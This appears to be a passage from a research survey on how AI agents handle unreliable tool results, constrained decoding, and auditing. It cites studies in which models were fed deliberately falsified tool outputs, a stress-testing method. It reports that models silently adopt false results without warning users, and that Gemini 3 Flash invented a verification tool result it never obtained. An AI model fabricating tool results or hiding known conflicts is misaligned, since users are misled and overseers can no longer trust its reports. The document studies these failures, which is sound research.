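Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by secretly altering the results of their tools. They rewrote search results to support a plausible wrong answer, replaced a main claim in document summaries written by another model, and changed the numbers that a code tool returned. The table shows how often models used the false information in their answers.

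| Tool | All cases | Cases the model gets right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The problem also affects stronger models. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used the false answer about half the time. They used it 33% to 40% of the time on the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

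Following the tool is often reasonable. Many of the search questions concerned facts that change, where a recent result should outweigh a model's memory, and a working code tool almost never returns a wrong product. But some models also abandoned correct answers about facts that can't change. All 14 models initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after they were given altered search results.

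Whether a model adopts a result seems to depend on the result's source as well as its content. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the code tool, but 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including access to tools, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

Some models gave the wrong answer even when their reasoning had flagged the problem. When the thinking version of Qwen3-235B adopted a false number from the code tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user.

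Prompts somewhat reduced the models' use of false tool results. Telling six models to check conflicting results with further calls reduced their use of the code tool's false numbers from 40.2% to 30.4% and of false search answers from 75.4% to 70.0%. Telling them to compare results with what they already knew worked better for search, at 67.6%, but when the results were correct, it lowered their accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9%.

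The main difficulty is getting a model to reject false tool results while still following correct ones. A model that never trusted its tools would pass every test with false results, so Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on both kinds of result. When the model's own answer was right and the tool was wrong, the models kept their answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When the tool was right and the model was wrong, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. Warning Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable raised the rate at which it kept its correct answers by 13 percentage points, but lowered the rate at which it followed correct tool results by 7. Human reviewers checked 120 responses that followed a false result and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

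Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and overrule a correct tool result. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of four models and four datasets. That figure doesn't show how often the models overruled correct results overall. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), Claude Haiku and Sonnet rejected correct results in at most 3.2% of trials. Training can make models more likely to disregard a tool, as with the reader model that learned to answer from memory instead of from retrieved passages.

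### Blocking tokens that break a format

Constrained decoding gives a developer certainty about the form of an output. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of formal rules for which texts are valid. Before each token, software works out which tokens could come next under the grammar and sets the probability of all the others to zero. In the notation of Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, slightly rewritten, the new probability of an allowed token v is

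p′(v) = p(v) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose a grammar allows the ratings "high" and "low", and the model gives "medium" 60%, "high" 30% and "low" 10%. Then Z is 0.4, and "high" gets 75% and "low" 25%. The output will always be a valid rating, even though the model's preferred answer was "medium". A prompt that asked for "high" or "low" could only have made those answers more likely.

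Enforcing the output format works very well against malformed tool calls. In one of Varlamov and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B made the required call in 33% of cases without enforcement and in 99% when the software enforced the format. Enforcement didn't improve the model's judgement about whether to believe the result.

A grammar can also remove options that the developer meant to keep. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) discusses grammars that require one of ten tool names, so the model has to call a tool even when none fits. The model might then send a legal question to a weather tool. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a grammar for a JSON answer blocks the markers that the model needs to call a tool.

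### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict output formats could make models worse at reasoning but better at classification, where a list of permitted answers rules out some mistakes. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that Kurt disputed the reasoning result, blaming the prompts and the way the researchers extracted answers.

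Lee and colleagues tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when a model first answered freely and then converted its answer in a second call.

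Newer closed models mostly had no such loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a format request than without one. GPT-5.4-nano also handled format requests well, but enforcing XML lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 59 points.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that enforcement can't lower the probability of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the grammar must allow the correct answer. The new probability of that answer is

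p′(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

with one Z for each token of the answer. No Z is greater than 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

The proof also counts an answer as correct only if it has the required form, and this scoring rule can determine whether enforcement appears to help or harm. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives an example in which a model would have written "89,000", but the grammar blocks the comma and the model writes "890000" instead. Suppose that after "89", the model gives 70% to ",000", 20% to "000" and 10% to "0000". Enforcement raises accuracy from 20% to 67% if only "89000" counts as correct, but lowers it from 90% to 67% if "89,000" would also have been accepted.

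Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and found that open models were as accurate or more accurate when the format was enforced. Enforcement helped most when the grammar contained information about the answer. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names, and a second model extracted the answer from the first model's reasoning. Requiring exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% when the reasoning came from Qwen3-1.7B.

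*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

These results needn't contradict the proof, because a grammar that covers the whole response also changes the reasoning. If a format puts the answer before the explanation, the model has to answer before it has written any steps. Even with the explanation first, the model has to fit its working into quoted strings and fields. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this particularly burdens small models, and describes the typical failure as "wrong answer, valid schema". Letting the model reason freely and enforcing the format only on the final answer avoids most of the problem.

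Developers can also enforce the opening of a model's reasoning, but this doesn't guarantee that useful steps follow. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually improved accuracy in mathematics but lowered it by 6.6% for Qwen3.5-4B on competition problems.

### What an inspector can check

Each method leaves a different record for someone who wants to check how a system reached an answer.

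| Method | What software can confirm | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | which calls the model made, with which inputs and results | whether they were the right calls, and whether the answer used the results |
| Program | that the code produces the stated output | whether the code describes the problem correctly |
| Constrained decoding | that the output fits the format | whether the content is right |
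| Ordinary written reasoning | simple features, such as length or language | whether the steps are right and whether the answer depends on them |

A log of tool calls can immediately expose a model's false report. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had to call a verification tool before continuing. It invented the result instead. Its text alone might have looked convincing, but the log contained no calls.

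Another advantage of programs and calls is that other people can rerun them. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that used a chemistry simulator to answer multiple-choice questions, and re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls. Some agents received the simulator's long reports in their context, while others had to look them up in a file. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents that had to use the file gave it as their answer less often.

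In one example, the simulator wrote the correct value both to its report and to an output file that the agent had set up. With the report in its context, the agent chose the right answer. When the report was not in its context, the agent never opened it, cut digits off the value in its own file and chose the wrong answer. The researchers could establish this without a human or model judge because every step up to the final choice left a request, a file or a number. The log doesn't show why the agent dropped the digits.
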